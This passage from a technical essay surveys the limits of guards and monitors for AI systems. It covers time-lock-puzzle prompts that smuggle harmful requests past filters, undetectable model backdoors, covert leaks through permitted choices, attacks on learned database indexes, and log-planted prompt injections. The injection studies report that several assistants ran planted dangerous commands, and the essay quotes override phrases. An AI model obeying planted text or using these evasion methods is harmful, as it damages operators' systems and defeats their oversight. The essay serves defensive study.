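In late 2025 ARIA cancelled a planned phase that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple said in the November interview that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. It later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems, although existing projects continued. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says this was because the programme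 had supposed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and rapid progress had falsified that hypothesis. If a model is openly available, people can use it without a gatekeeper, so the gatekeeper can't protect anyone from it.

Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, writes in the May 2026 plan that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which has £59 million and is due to end in 2027, now aims to make society more resilient by using AI to produce verified software, beginning with cybersecurity. The stated reason for the change concerns adoption and timing, and ARIA has not reported a flaw in the mathematics. But the change leaves the broad version of the gatekeeper, which would use a world model of a power grid or a hospital, without the demonstrations that were meant to show it works.

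The new targets are closer to the narrow proofs. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall for connections between pieces of critical infrastructure. Engineers can write a specification for a firewall, and proving that the firewall meets it requires no model of human behaviour. ARIA's funding call in the summer of 2026 invited teams to build and verify security-critical components, and other teams to test those components by attacking them.

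## What proofs rule out

A firewall that checks every connection can enforce only some policies, however carefully engineers build and verify it. Theorists have proved many of these limits, usually by showing that no checker of a certain kind can enforce a certain policy perfectly. An operator can't learn from such a proof how often a particular checker will fail.

### Rules about events and targets for averages

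Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied mechanisms that follow a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break the policy. Reference monitors and firewalls both work this way. They have a record of what the program has done so far, but no information about what it will do later or what it would have done with different inputs. Schneider proved that such a mechanism can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

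- Each run of the program obeys or breaks the policy by itself, regardless of other runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, no later event can put it right.
- A run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

Theorists call a policy that meets all three a safety property, a technical term meaning only that some specified bad thing never happens. "Never grant a request from someone off shift" qualifies because the checker can test each request as it arrives, and nothing that happens later can make a wrongful grant acceptable. The rule may also depend on earlier events. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The checker only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, block every attempt to send.

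A percentage target fails the second condition. Suppose the hospital wants no more than 1% of grants to go to people without a clinical reason, and one of the first ten grants is wrong. The rate is then 10%, but it falls to 1% if the next 90 grants are right. A checker that stops the service after ten grants cuts off a run that might have met the target, while one that waits may let the service miss it.

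Targets that cover many runs also fail the first condition. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example of a mean response time below one second across all runs of a system. Whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are, so a checker can't judge that run by itself. The same is true of a target for the share of requests that a service answers within a set time. Clarkson and Schneider call a policy on whole sets of runs a hyperproperty.

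The hospital can replace such a target with a stricter rule that a checker can enforce, such as a daily cap on emergency grants. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows that one counter per recipient is enough to enforce a daily cap on the money an AI assistant may transfer to each. The hospital's cap would limit the number of emergency grants but not the share that are wrong.

A checker can't enforce some policies even though they meet all three conditions. If a policy says emergency staff must get a record within five seconds, a run that misses the deadline has broken the policy for good. The checker can only stop the program, and, as Schneider points out, it can't stop time from passing. Similarly, once a seller has taken a customer's payment, the checker can prevent the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it. Designers have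 to get guarantees of this kind from the system itself, for example by reserving computing capacity for emergencies.

Schneider's theorem covers only mechanisms that monitor a program as it runs and stop it before it breaks a rule. It doesn't cover analysis done before the program runs, such as the Dafny proofs of agent frameworks. It also assumes complete mediation, which means that every relevant action goes through the checker. A program can get around the rule against sending after reading if it has a way to send messages that the checker doesn't recognise as sending.

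### Checkers that hold back or replace actions

A checker that can edit a program's actions can enforce more policies than one that can only stop the program. For example, a policy might require that a confirmation eventually follow every payment. A checker that can only stop the program can't enforce this, because the confirmation may still come and so there is no definite moment at which a run breaks the policy. An "edit automaton" can enforce it by holding the payment back until the confirmation arrives and then releasing both. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes the policies such checkers can enforce as "infinite renewal" properties, which include every safety property and some requirements that something eventually happens.

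How much an editing checker can enforce depends on its control over each action. The same paper distinguishes actions that the checker can both block and insert, those it can only insert, those it can only block, and those it can only observe, such as the passage of time.

Agents that call tools often take actions that nobody can undo. Ray proves that a gate in front of such actions is strictly weaker than an edit automaton, which can hold actions back and release them later. Suppose a policy requires a confirmation after every payment. The gate must decide when the agent proposes the payment. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may disrupt a run that would have obeyed the policy. Letting the gate substitute a different action doesn't enlarge the set of policies it can enforce. The hospital would have the same problem with a rule requiring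 a written justification after every emergency access. The checker can't withhold the record until the cardiologist writes the justification, because the cardiologist needs the record first.

Ray's results on exact enforcement assume that the gate's checks return correct answers. A gate can use a list to check whether a recipient is approved, but it must rely on a fallible judge to decide whether an email contains personal data. The operator then has to choose between missing more violations and blocking more legitimate emails. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical theorem of statistics, to show that for any given miss rate there is a lowest possible rate of false blocks. No rule or combination of judges can go below that rate with the same information, although better information may lower it. The theorem doesn't supply either rate, so operators have to measure both. Measurements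 based on recorded proposals can mislead, because a blocked agent may try something else.

### Questions that no algorithm can answer

A guard on a language model's output often has to judge what a text means or what it would do. A perfect guard would block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show that, if the model could produce any finite text, a program can be a perfect guard if and only if the policy is decidable, which means that some algorithm can determine for every text whether the policy forbids it. Such an algorithm can serve as the guard, and a perfect guard's verdicts supply such an algorithm.

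Many policies on the effects of a program are undecidable. Suppose the hospital forbids the model to write any program that would delete patient records. For any program P, we can remove its effects on the outside world and build a new program that runs P and then deletes the records. The new program deletes them exactly when P finishes. A guard that judged every program correctly could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that.

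| Policy | Is a perfect checker possible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The output contains no phrase from a fixed list | Yes | A simple scan finds every match |
| The output is not a program that would ever perform a listed action | No | The guard would have to solve Turing's problem |
| A running program performs no listed action | Yes | The monitor sees each action and can stop it |
| The output is not a false statement of arithmetic | No | Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out the algorithm |
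| The output would not lead a perfectly obedient reader to a listed action | No | The message could tell the reader to carry out any program |
| Any fixed policy, for outputs up to a set length | Yes, in principle | The forbidden texts form a finite list |

The second and third rows are the most useful to a designer. No guard can always tell from a script whether it would delete records, but a gatekeeper in front of the database can refuse every deletion when the script attempts it. This is why Amer and colleagues favour controlling an agent's actions at the system's boundary over judging its text in advance. The gatekeeper loses this advantage when the text itself is harmful, as when an agent writes a file that another, unmonitored machine will run.

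These proofs have little bearing on everyday accuracy. Some assume that a model can produce any text, which is false of deployed models because they have length limits, although a perfect guard that exists in principle may still be impractical to find or run. The fifth row assumes a perfectly obedient reader, which humans are not, so it doesn't concern persuasion. For an undecidable policy, every guard misjudges infinitely many texts, but nearly all of those texts may never come up in use. Amer and colleagues prove that for any pattern of use there is a guard that blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks anything permitted. The guard uses a finite list of the outputs that account for nearly all use, passes the permitted ones and blocks everything else. However, no general algorithm can produce these guards for every undecidable policy.

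A low average error is less reassuring when someone is looking for inputs that make the guard fail. If one use in 1,000 is an attack and one attack in ten gets a forbidden output past the guard, one use in 10,000 causes harm, even if the guard makes no mistakes with ordinary users.

### Filters with less computing time than the model

Operators often put a small filter that uses little compute in front of a large model to catch harmful prompts. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove that, if time-lock puzzles exist, there are models for which every such filter fails.

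A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. In the standard version, the maker multiplies two large secret primes to get a number n, picks a starting number, and asks for the result of squaring it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. If n has 2,048 binary digits and t is one billion, the maker needs a few thousand multiplications, while the solver needs a billion squarings, one after another. This assumes that there is no shortcut without the primes, which nobody has proved. A quantum computer would break this version, but cryptographers have built others that may resist one.

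The attack uses the puzzle to hide a harmful request inside an innocent prompt:

1. The attacker encrypts the request with the puzzle's answer as the key, then packs the puzzle and the encrypted request into a string of bits that looks random.
2. The attacker takes an ordinary program that writes harmless prompts by choosing each word partly at random, and uses the string in place of the random choices. The prompt reads like any other from that program.
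3. The target model works backwards from the words to the choices, recovers the string, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, and without the answer it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. Ball and colleagues also prove that if the attacker and the model share a secret key, even a filter with more computing time than the model fails, as long as it can't break the encryption. A similar construction defeats filters on the model's output, but that proof defines harm by a puzzle hidden in the text.

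The target model is contrived, since somebody has to build it to look for hidden puzzles and obey them. The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that ordinary models behave this way. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had seemed only theoretical. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to rely on a filter alone when the model comes from an untrusted supplier. It doesn't show how often the filters that operators use now fail, which only tests can measure.

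Ball and colleagues' theorems do not cover several kinds of filter, so they do not fully support the conclusion that designers cannot separate an AI system's intelligence from its judgement. They do not apply to a filter that can read the model's weights. A filter that rewrites prompts would scramble the hidden string, and the proof extends to it only if the attacker can hide text in a way that survives the rewriting. The main theorem also does not cover a filter with as much computing time as the model. Ball and colleagues consider such a filter pointless because the operator could use it in place of the model, but a program with enough time to solve a puzzle may still lack the model's skills.

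A gatekeeper on actions escapes as well, because it checks what the model tries to do and never has to interpret the prompt.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

An operator who can't rely on a filter might want to move the model into the trusted part instead. Thorough inspection alone can't justify this, for a reason given in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company returns an accurate model with a backdoor and keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the model approves it. The company could then sell these alterations to applicants.

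The first construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can verify. The model treats the last few digits of the numbers in an application as a signature and reverses its decision if the signature is valid. The bank could test the model on millions of applications and never produce a valid signature by chance. This method works on any model, but the proof applies only if the bank tests the model without reading its weights.

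The second construction escapes detection even if the bank inspects all the weights and training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm starts from. To tell these from untampered random numbers, the bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The proof covers only simple networks with one hidden layer.

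Later papers cover larger networks, but only under certain conditions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to some language models. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), that extension relies on a method of scrambling programs that is far too slow for practical use, and even the honest models must contain scrambled programs.

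In Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction for deep networks, the trainer plants a secret pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can add it to an input with hardly any effect on the output, so the rest of the system receives nearly the same output for two very different inputs. Finding such a pair without the secret is intractable. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power has only a slight chance of telling the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The proof requires a first layer of random numbers that training never changes, which ordinary language models don't have. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that in one of the 2022 constructions, an outsider without the key could find stronger attacks than the backdoor gave its owner.

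An attacker who can only plant mislabelled training examples is in a weaker position. Kaneko (*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, 2026) argues that any training process that installs a backdoor from labelled examples has learned which inputs trigger it. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same process and learn the same thing. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attacker's training can't install it either. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender both succeeded with one kind of secret trigger and did no better than chance with a harder kind. The defender needs enough examples of the trigger, and a careful attacker will make them scarce. The argument also doesn't cover a supplier who controls the weights or the random numbers.

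Operators can sometimes neutralize a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this depends on the structure of the correct answers. The idea is easiest to see when the model should compute a simple proportion, such as a dose from a patient's weight. To get the dose for 70 kg, the operator picks a random weight, say 23 kg, asks for the doses at 23 kg and 93 kg, and subtracts the first from the second, so the attacker's chosen input never reaches the model. Nobody has a formula of this kind for deciding who should see a patient's record.

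Any general defence also has limits. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) considers attackers whose method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. When computing power is limited, defending against these attackers is easier than learning the function, but defence is impossible for families of functions rich enough that their workings can be hidden.

None of this work shows that a supplier has planted such a backdoor, and inspection can still find carelessly made ones. But to treat its adviser as a trusted component, the hospital would need grounds to trust whoever trained it, as well as a clean inspection. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a customer could supply the random numbers and require proof that the supplier ran the agreed algorithm. They note that this helps when the supplier provides only computing power, and much less when the customer also depends on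 the supplier's expertise. The proof about the hard-deny set holds even if whoever trained the adviser can't be trusted.

### Leaking information through permitted choices

Even when a gatekeeper stops every forbidden action, an adviser can send information to an accomplice through its choice among permitted ones. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, describes a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the data can't reach the program's owner. The program might write to a file that the owner can read, or vary the load on the computer in a pattern that the owner can observe. The owner also has to receive a bill, and the program might encode data in the amount. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills could cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take much stronger measures.

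The hospital adviser's recommendations resemble the bill. Suppose a clerk may see patients' appointment times but not their diagnoses, while the adviser reads the full record before it answers each request. For a legitimate request about appointments, the adviser can recommend permit, permit with monitoring or permit temporarily, and the gatekeeper accepts any of the three. If an attacker has corrupted the adviser and agreed on a code with the clerk, one answer is enough to reveal whether a patient has HIV.

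Learning a longer secret takes more requests. With k options per answer, n answers can distinguish kⁿ possibilities, so each answer carries up to log₂ k bits. If the hospital uses a catalogue of 65,536 diagnoses and each answer has three options, ten answers are slightly too few, because they distinguish only 59,049 possibilities. Eleven distinguish 177,147, so the clerk can learn any diagnosis with eleven permitted requests.

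| What the adviser can choose | Bits per answer | Requests needed to reveal one of 65,536 diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of permit | 1.58 | 11 |
| Two kinds of permit | 1 | 16 |
| Two kinds, but the gatekeeper replaces half of the answers with a coin toss | 0.19 | About 85, with efficient coding |
| Nothing, because a fixed rule sets the answer | 0 | The answers reveal nothing |

Lampson points out that noise in a channel slows a leak, but suitable coding still gets the message through, as the third row illustrates. Lampson's remedy is for the customer to determine everything that goes into the channel, as in the last row. This stops the leak completely, but it also leaves the adviser with no influence on the answer. A less demanding alternative, also from Lampson, is to limit the rate of leakage and accept what remains. For instance, a limit of five requests per patient would protect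 the full diagnosis but not the patient's HIV status. These figures are upper limits on what a corrupted adviser could leak, and an honest adviser may leak almost nothing.

A gatekeeper can't catch this kind of leak by watching more closely. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that arranges meetings and may share when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. Suppose the user is free on Tuesday and Thursday, and the assistant offers Tuesday if a busy period is a confidential interview and Thursday if it is an ordinary meeting. Either offer is allowed, but the choice between them leaks why the user is busy. The leak depends on what the assistant would have offered if the reason had been different, which the gatekeeper can't see by watching what it did offer.

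Pandey and colleagues prove that a checker that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any leak of this kind. An honest assistant could have produced the same run, so a checker that flagged it would also flag the honest assistant. Nine language model judges almost always approved the actions when they saw them one at a time, but flagged the leak when they saw two runs side by side. None of the six guardrail systems the paper surveys compares runs.

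An operator can make that comparison by running the adviser twice, with the same permitted facts but a different secret each time. If the adviser's choices are partly random, one pair of runs proves nothing, and even many pairs give only statistical evidence. The operator can also block every message once the assistant has read something confidential, accepting some false alarms. The simplest protection is to withhold the secret, since an adviser that never reads the diagnoses can't leak them. But the hospital's adviser needs the notes to judge emergency requests.

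## Attack experiments on systems with a learned component

An adviser can leak secrets or crash a service even if its advice affects only speed. Schuster, Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this on database software in *Learned Systems Security* (2022). They studied "learned systems", which use machine learning internally to save time or memory. A learned index, for example, predicts where a record sits and then searches around that spot until it finds the record. A poor prediction makes the search longer, but the user still gets the right record.

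### Finding the routes that learning opens

Schuster and colleagues trace the new risks to two causes. Learning creates new flows of information, because a model fitted to everyone's past data and queries affects how the system handles the next query. It also tends to weaken worst-case behaviour, because designers train models to do well on average and often give up the guarantees of the older method. The risks are greatest where several users share the learned component. For example, a database can forbid one user to read another's records but still run both users' queries through an optimiser that has learned from both.

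Their method has three steps:

1. List the learned components, the information flows that learning adds and any worst-case limits that it removes.
2. Check whether those changes make three known attacks possible: inputs crafted to cause bad predictions, leakage of training data, and poisoning.
3. Work out what an attacker could do to the whole system by these means. Someone who shares the system can send requests and time the answers, while an outsider has to disturb the conditions under which the model trains or watch a side channel.

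Some databases forecast their workload and build a temporary index on any column they expect to be busy. The forecast is learned from all users' past queries, so the speed of a new query could leak information about that training data. A user who gets unusually fast answers when querying a column could infer that other people are using it heavily.

The last step is needed because attackers can usually see only how long the whole system took, not the model's predictions. They also have less control over training than most poisoning research assumes, since many of these systems learn from their own measurements of running time.

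Schuster and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of learned system, including job schedulers, network routers and memory managers. They concluded that learning makes timing attacks and poisoning possible in all eight kinds that users normally share. They were stricter about crafted inputs. For example, they did not attribute overloading a job scheduler to learning, because an attacker can already do that by submitting heavy jobs. They based these conclusions on the systems' designs and tested them by building three attacks.

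### Inferring past queries from BAO

A database can usually choose among several plans for answering a query, such as combining tables in different orders, and a slow plan may take many times longer than a fast one. BAO is a learned query optimiser that Microsoft uses in production, according to Schuster and colleagues. It chooses among several configurations of the PostgreSQL database's optimiser, each of which produces its own plan. BAO retrains regularly on the latest batch of queries, so it is more likely to choose a fast plan for a query it has recently seen. An attacker can therefore run a query and time it to try to find out whether somebody else ran it recently.

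Schuster and colleagues first checked that a query's running time depends on whether BAO has trained on it. They timed 40 benchmark queries, each with and without that query in the training data. Many ran much more slowly when BAO hadn't seen them. The difference almost disappeared when they switched off the learning, which rules out the database's ordinary caching as the cause.

To prepare the full attack, an attacker who knows the database's contents and BAO's options measures how long each plan for the target query takes. The attacker also trains copies of BAO with and without the target to learn how often each version picks each plan. Timing the real system once, accurate to a second, then reveals which plan BAO chose, and that choice is evidence of whether the target was in the last batch.

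They simulated this attack on 167 complex queries. For each target query, they trained BAO 50 times on 100 random queries and 50 times with the target replacing one of them. For a quarter of the targets, a positive result, meaning that somebody had run the query, was correct more than 90% of the time, but the attack produced one in only 24% of the runs that included the target. For another 22% of the targets, a positive result was correct at most 60% of the time, little better than chance.

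These figures assume that the target is in the batch half the time, and real targets may be much rarer. In the experiment, an attack that detects 24% of targets and is right in 90% of its alarms also raises a false alarm in about 2.7% of the batches without the target. If only one batch in 100 contains the target, the attacker gets 24 correct alarms and about 264 false ones over 10,000 batches. The attack is therefore most useful to someone who already has good reason to suspect the query. Schuster and colleagues also chose the most revealing plan for each target after seeing the runs, so luck may account for some of the precision.

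### Filling ALEX's memory

An index finds records by a key, such as a patient number. The traditional design is the B-tree, which keeps the keys in order in a shallow tree. Its lookup time grows only with the logarithm of the number of keys, whatever the keys are. A learned index instead fits straight lines to the relation between keys and their positions, and it is often faster and takes less memory.

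ALEX is a learned index that accepts new keys. When a node gets too crowded, ALEX usually splits it in two. The node's parent keeps an array of pointers, each covering an equal slice of the key range. If several pointers lead to the node, ALEX divides them between the two halves. If only one does, ALEX doubles the array to get a second pointer.

Schuster and colleagues found a way to make ALEX do this repeatedly. The attacker picks a random value and inserts keys just below it, each slightly smaller than the last. The new keys all land at the left edge of the same region, so the leftmost node keeps splitting. Once the spare pointers at that edge run out, every split doubles the array, and ten splits make it about 1,000 times larger. ALEX caps each array at 16 MB, so the attacker moves to another random value after 10,000 keys and starts again. Most of the new pointers are idle, but ALEX can't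 reassign them because its designers wanted to avoid retraining the upper levels.

With 10 million keys in the index, ordinary insertions never needed much more than 10 GB of memory. The attacker's insertions pushed memory use past 100 GB in 107 seconds on one dataset and 136 seconds on the other, and crashed a server with 512 GB in 12 and 15 minutes. A machine with 16 GB crashed in 14 seconds, after 14 million insertions. The attacker needed only permission to insert keys and a rough idea of their range. An operator could block users whose insertions cause too many splits, but an attacker can evade this by inserting keys more slowly or opening more accounts.

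In *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes*, Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng (2023) made the learned index ALEX run out of memory by inserting only a few hundred duplicate keys. ALEX splits a node to relieve crowding, but no split can separate identical keys, so it keeps splitting and doubling until the memory is full. This version of the attack works only if the index accepts duplicates.

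### Poisoning at build time and at run time

Attackers can also target an index's predictions. *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia, 2020) presented the first poisoning attack on a learned index, in this case a read-only index trained once on its keys. Each added key shifts the position of every later key by one, so a few well-chosen keys can make a fitted line less accurate for many legitimate keys. Adding such keys before training raised the index's mean squared prediction error by up to 300 times.

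A 300-fold increase in squared error makes the typical error about 17 times larger. A search that doubles its reach at each step needs only about four more doublings, and as many halvings, to cover the extra distance, so lookups don't become 300 times slower. Kornaropoulos and colleagues measured errors rather than lookup times because they did not have the original index's fast code.

The 2020 attack is close to the best possible. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) computes an upper bound on the squared error that a given number of added keys can cause in one fitted line. Over 3,000 test cases, the bound averaged only 3% above the error the attack achieved. An operator who knows the legitimate keys can use the bound to work out the worst case in advance.

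Poisoning at build time hardly slows lookups in ALEX, a learned index. Jue (2026), in *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, chose keys to maximise the model's error and added them before building the index, in amounts from 5% to 20% of the original data. Lookups took between 0.86 and 1.03 times as long as on clean data, a spread Jue attributes mainly to noise. Jue argues that ALEX absorbs the distortion by adapting its structure to the data.

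When Jue instead inserted keys in batches into a running ALEX index, lookups of the original keys became up to 2.8 times slower and often stayed slow. The insertions crowd particular nodes and force the index to expand and split them, and these changes accumulate. The effect was weakest on a dataset of Facebook identifiers, because the new keys fell within a narrow range of the existing keys and damaged only a small part of the index.

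An attacker who could see ALEX's internal structure ended up doing little better than one who inserted random keys. The attack is therefore easy, but the cause of the slowdown is less certain. Jue notes that ordinary growth or a data migration could put similar stress on the index. Jue ran a B-tree only in the build-time tests, so the study doesn't show how much an ordinary index would have slowed under the same insertions.

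The slowdown of 2.8 times and the earlier crashes differ mostly because the researchers ran different attacks and measured different things. Jue inserted at most 200,000 keys, compared with 14 million in the fastest crash by Schuster and colleagues, and did not try the duplicate-key attack. Jue also timed only lookups, not insertions. Yang and colleagues measured the throughput of whole workloads, including writes, and cut it by a factor of up to 1,641 with a separate attack that forces ALEX to retrain constantly.

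### An index with guarantees

The PGM-index avoids ALEX's worst cases. It fits the keys with as few line segments as possible while keeping every prediction within ε positions of the key's actual position, where the operator chooses ε. It then searches only that range. Its designers proved limits on its time and memory that hold for any set of keys.

Schuster and colleagues showed that the learned index still leaks information. Keys that are harder to fit need more segments and sometimes an extra level in the index, which slows every lookup, including an attacker's lookups of their own keys. They compared two equally large sets of other users' keys, one following a single broad bell curve and the other 50 narrow ones. With ε at 64, the attacker's lookups averaged 240 nanoseconds with the first set and 194 with the second. A B-tree took about 185 with either. For these measurements, they rebuilt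 the index in fresh memory between lookups. Without that step, the B-tree also showed a small difference, caused by the hardware.

This attack distinguishes two candidate distributions but doesn't read anyone's keys. The 46-nanosecond gap is an average over 50 experiments on one machine. A remote attacker would have to detect it through ordinary network delays, which the experiment did not include.

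The guarantees don't prevent poisoning either. In *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index*, Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026) assume an attacker who knows ε and all the legitimate keys, and who adds keys before the operator builds the index. By adding 10% more keys, they increased the number of segments, and the size of the index, by up to 120 times. The guarantees still hold, but operators choose the PGM-index because it usually does far better than its worst case, and a small number of added keys can remove most of that advantage. Lookup time increases less than memory use because it grows with the logarithm of the number of segments, so 120 times as many segments add only about seven steps.

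This and Jue's finding that build-time poisoning hardly affects ALEX can both hold, because Jue timed lookups, while Sato and colleagues mainly measured size. ALEX and the PGM-index also have different weak points. A tight run of neighbouring keys that makes ALEX split repeatedly usually fits on a single segment of the PGM-index and does little harm there.

Worst-case limits are still useful because they rule out crashes like ALEX's. Timing leaks are harder to remove. A system could make every answer take the same amount of time, but then learning would no longer make it faster for users. Schuster and colleagues suggest differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any single record, and note that its effect on the speed of learned systems was still an open question.

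### Planting explanations in logs

Attacks on an index change how fast a system answers or how many resources it uses. If the adviser reads text, an attacker can also change what it recommends, much as false sensor readings can mislead a model that predicts when a machine needs maintenance. Operations teams have begun to use language models to find the causes of faults from telemetry, which includes logs, performance figures and records of requests. Software usually logs a failed request along with the text that caused the failure, so anyone who can send a bad request can add text to the log.

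Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, automated an attack on such assistants. Their program finds every page and form that accepts input, then sends malformed requests with a planted message in the fields. The message gives a false cause for the errors and a harmful fix. In one test, the program asked a social network to follow a user whose "name" was a sentence blaming the errors on the web server and recommending an upgrade from the attacker's software source. The site logged that no user with that name existed. The many failed requests set off an alert, which started the assistant. It read the log and recommended the attacker's fix. It also added the server's real version number, which was not in the message, making the false diagnosis more convincing to a human reviewer.

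Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials with three test applications, two assistant designs, two models and three harmful fixes. The assistant recommended the attacker's fix in about 90% of the trials. Another language model judged whether the recommendation matched the attacker's fix, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand. The rate was lowest, at 82%, for a hotel-booking application, where the attacker could write only in web addresses and the encoding of the addresses garbled the message.

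*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as assistants that could run commands on a cloud service. Shah planted 32 messages in logs and error reports and gave each model five trials with each message. The test software intercepted the commands, so they did no harm. Shah counted an attack as successful if the model's first dangerous command matched the planted one exactly. The table gives the results for five of the models.

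| Model | Ran the planted command when allowed to fix faults | Ran it when told only to report | Ran any dangerous command under attack, when allowed to fix faults | The same on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

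The last column comes from ten logs with ordinary errors and no planted commands. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on these logs as under attack, so the attack doesn't explain all of its dangerous commands. Llama's 44% would worry an operator even without an attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised an injection in 72% of the trials and never ran a planted command, but the planted text still seems to have led it to run dangerous commands of its own.

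Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 96% of the time in the study by Pasquini and colleagues and 52.5% of the time in Shah's. Pasquini and colleagues tailored their messages to each application and counted any recommendation equivalent to the attacker's fix as a success, whereas Shah used a fixed set of messages and required the exact command.

Attackers can use the same route to hide an intrusion. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested an assistant that reads security logs, using one small model, GPT-4o mini, and synthetic logs. A single request can carry both an attack and a note that excuses it. A fake administrator's note led the model to label 68% of the malicious entries harmless. When the model was asked for a summary, a fake end-of-log marker followed by a verdict of "harmless" made it omit or play down the attack 96% of the time. Planted text that only looked encoded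 had no effect on any task, which suggests that the model seldom missed these intrusions on its own.

Text that looks like ordinary technical advice works as an attack, but crude commands did badly in all three studies. "Ignore previous instructions" never led Pandey and Bhujang's model to label an attack harmless. Pasquini and colleagues tried ten standard prompt injections on the setup that had been easiest to attack, and none worked. In Shah's tests, GPT-4o resisted a message marked "SYSTEM OVERRIDE" in all five trials but followed one that cited a made-up operating procedure in all five.

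Success rates like these go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulator from earlier published results, and it predicted that direct commands would succeed 92% of the time when the actual rate was zero. All the models in these studies now have successors, so the rates can't be assumed to hold for current assistants.

### Defences for assistants that read logs

The simplest defence in Shah's tests was an instruction to report findings and not carry out fixes. It stopped nearly all the planted commands with every model except Llama, but it also rules out automatic repair, and a false report can still mislead its reader.

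Microsoft's prompt-injection filter caught one of Shah's 32 messages and Google's caught none, although both flagged the same messages outside a log. Timestamps, service names and error codes apparently cause the filters to classify the planted text as legitimate. Pasquini and colleagues' messages also got past Microsoft's filter and two other detectors.

Pandey and Bhujang compared three simple defences. All three label each field and warn the model that the field's contents are untrusted data. One adds a filter for suspicious words, and another limits the model to a fixed set of answers.

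| Defence | False administrator's note, labelling | Fake end-of-log marker, summaries | Average over all attacks and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Labels and warning | 15% | 75% | 17.3% |
| Labels, warning and word filter | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
| Labels, warning and fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 11.8% |

The averages overstate how well the defences work because they include attacks that almost never succeed, and an attacker would choose one that does. Fixed answers had the lowest average, but the best attack still succeeded against a third or more of the labels and summaries. The false administrator's note worked more often with fixed answers than with the warning alone. Restricting the answers doesn't stop the note from influencing which one the model picks.

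Pasquini and colleagues got a better result by removing the attacker's text. Before the assistant goes into service, their defence sends harmless requests with a marker word in every field and looks for the word in the telemetry. Software then writes a template for each kind of entry in which the word appears. When the assistant later asks for logs, the templates replace whatever users typed with labels such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the assistant can still link forty errors to one user. When they repeated their attacks against assistants with this defence, none succeeded.

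The experiments did not include new attacks designed to get round the templates. An attacker who finds a field that the operator missed, or an entry without a regular structure, might still get a message through. The defence also suits some tasks better than others. Somebody diagnosing a fault seldom needs the words a user typed, but an assistant that looks for intrusions often needs the attacker's own text as evidence. The hospital's adviser has to read the typed reason, so the hospital can't replace that text with a label.

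### Comparing with the same system without learning

These experiments show that a route of attack exists, but not how often attackers use it. Their success rates are the share of attempts that worked under conditions the researchers chose, and none of the studies counted attacks on commercial products in use. As with Anderson's tiger teams, failed attempts would not have shown that a system was secure.

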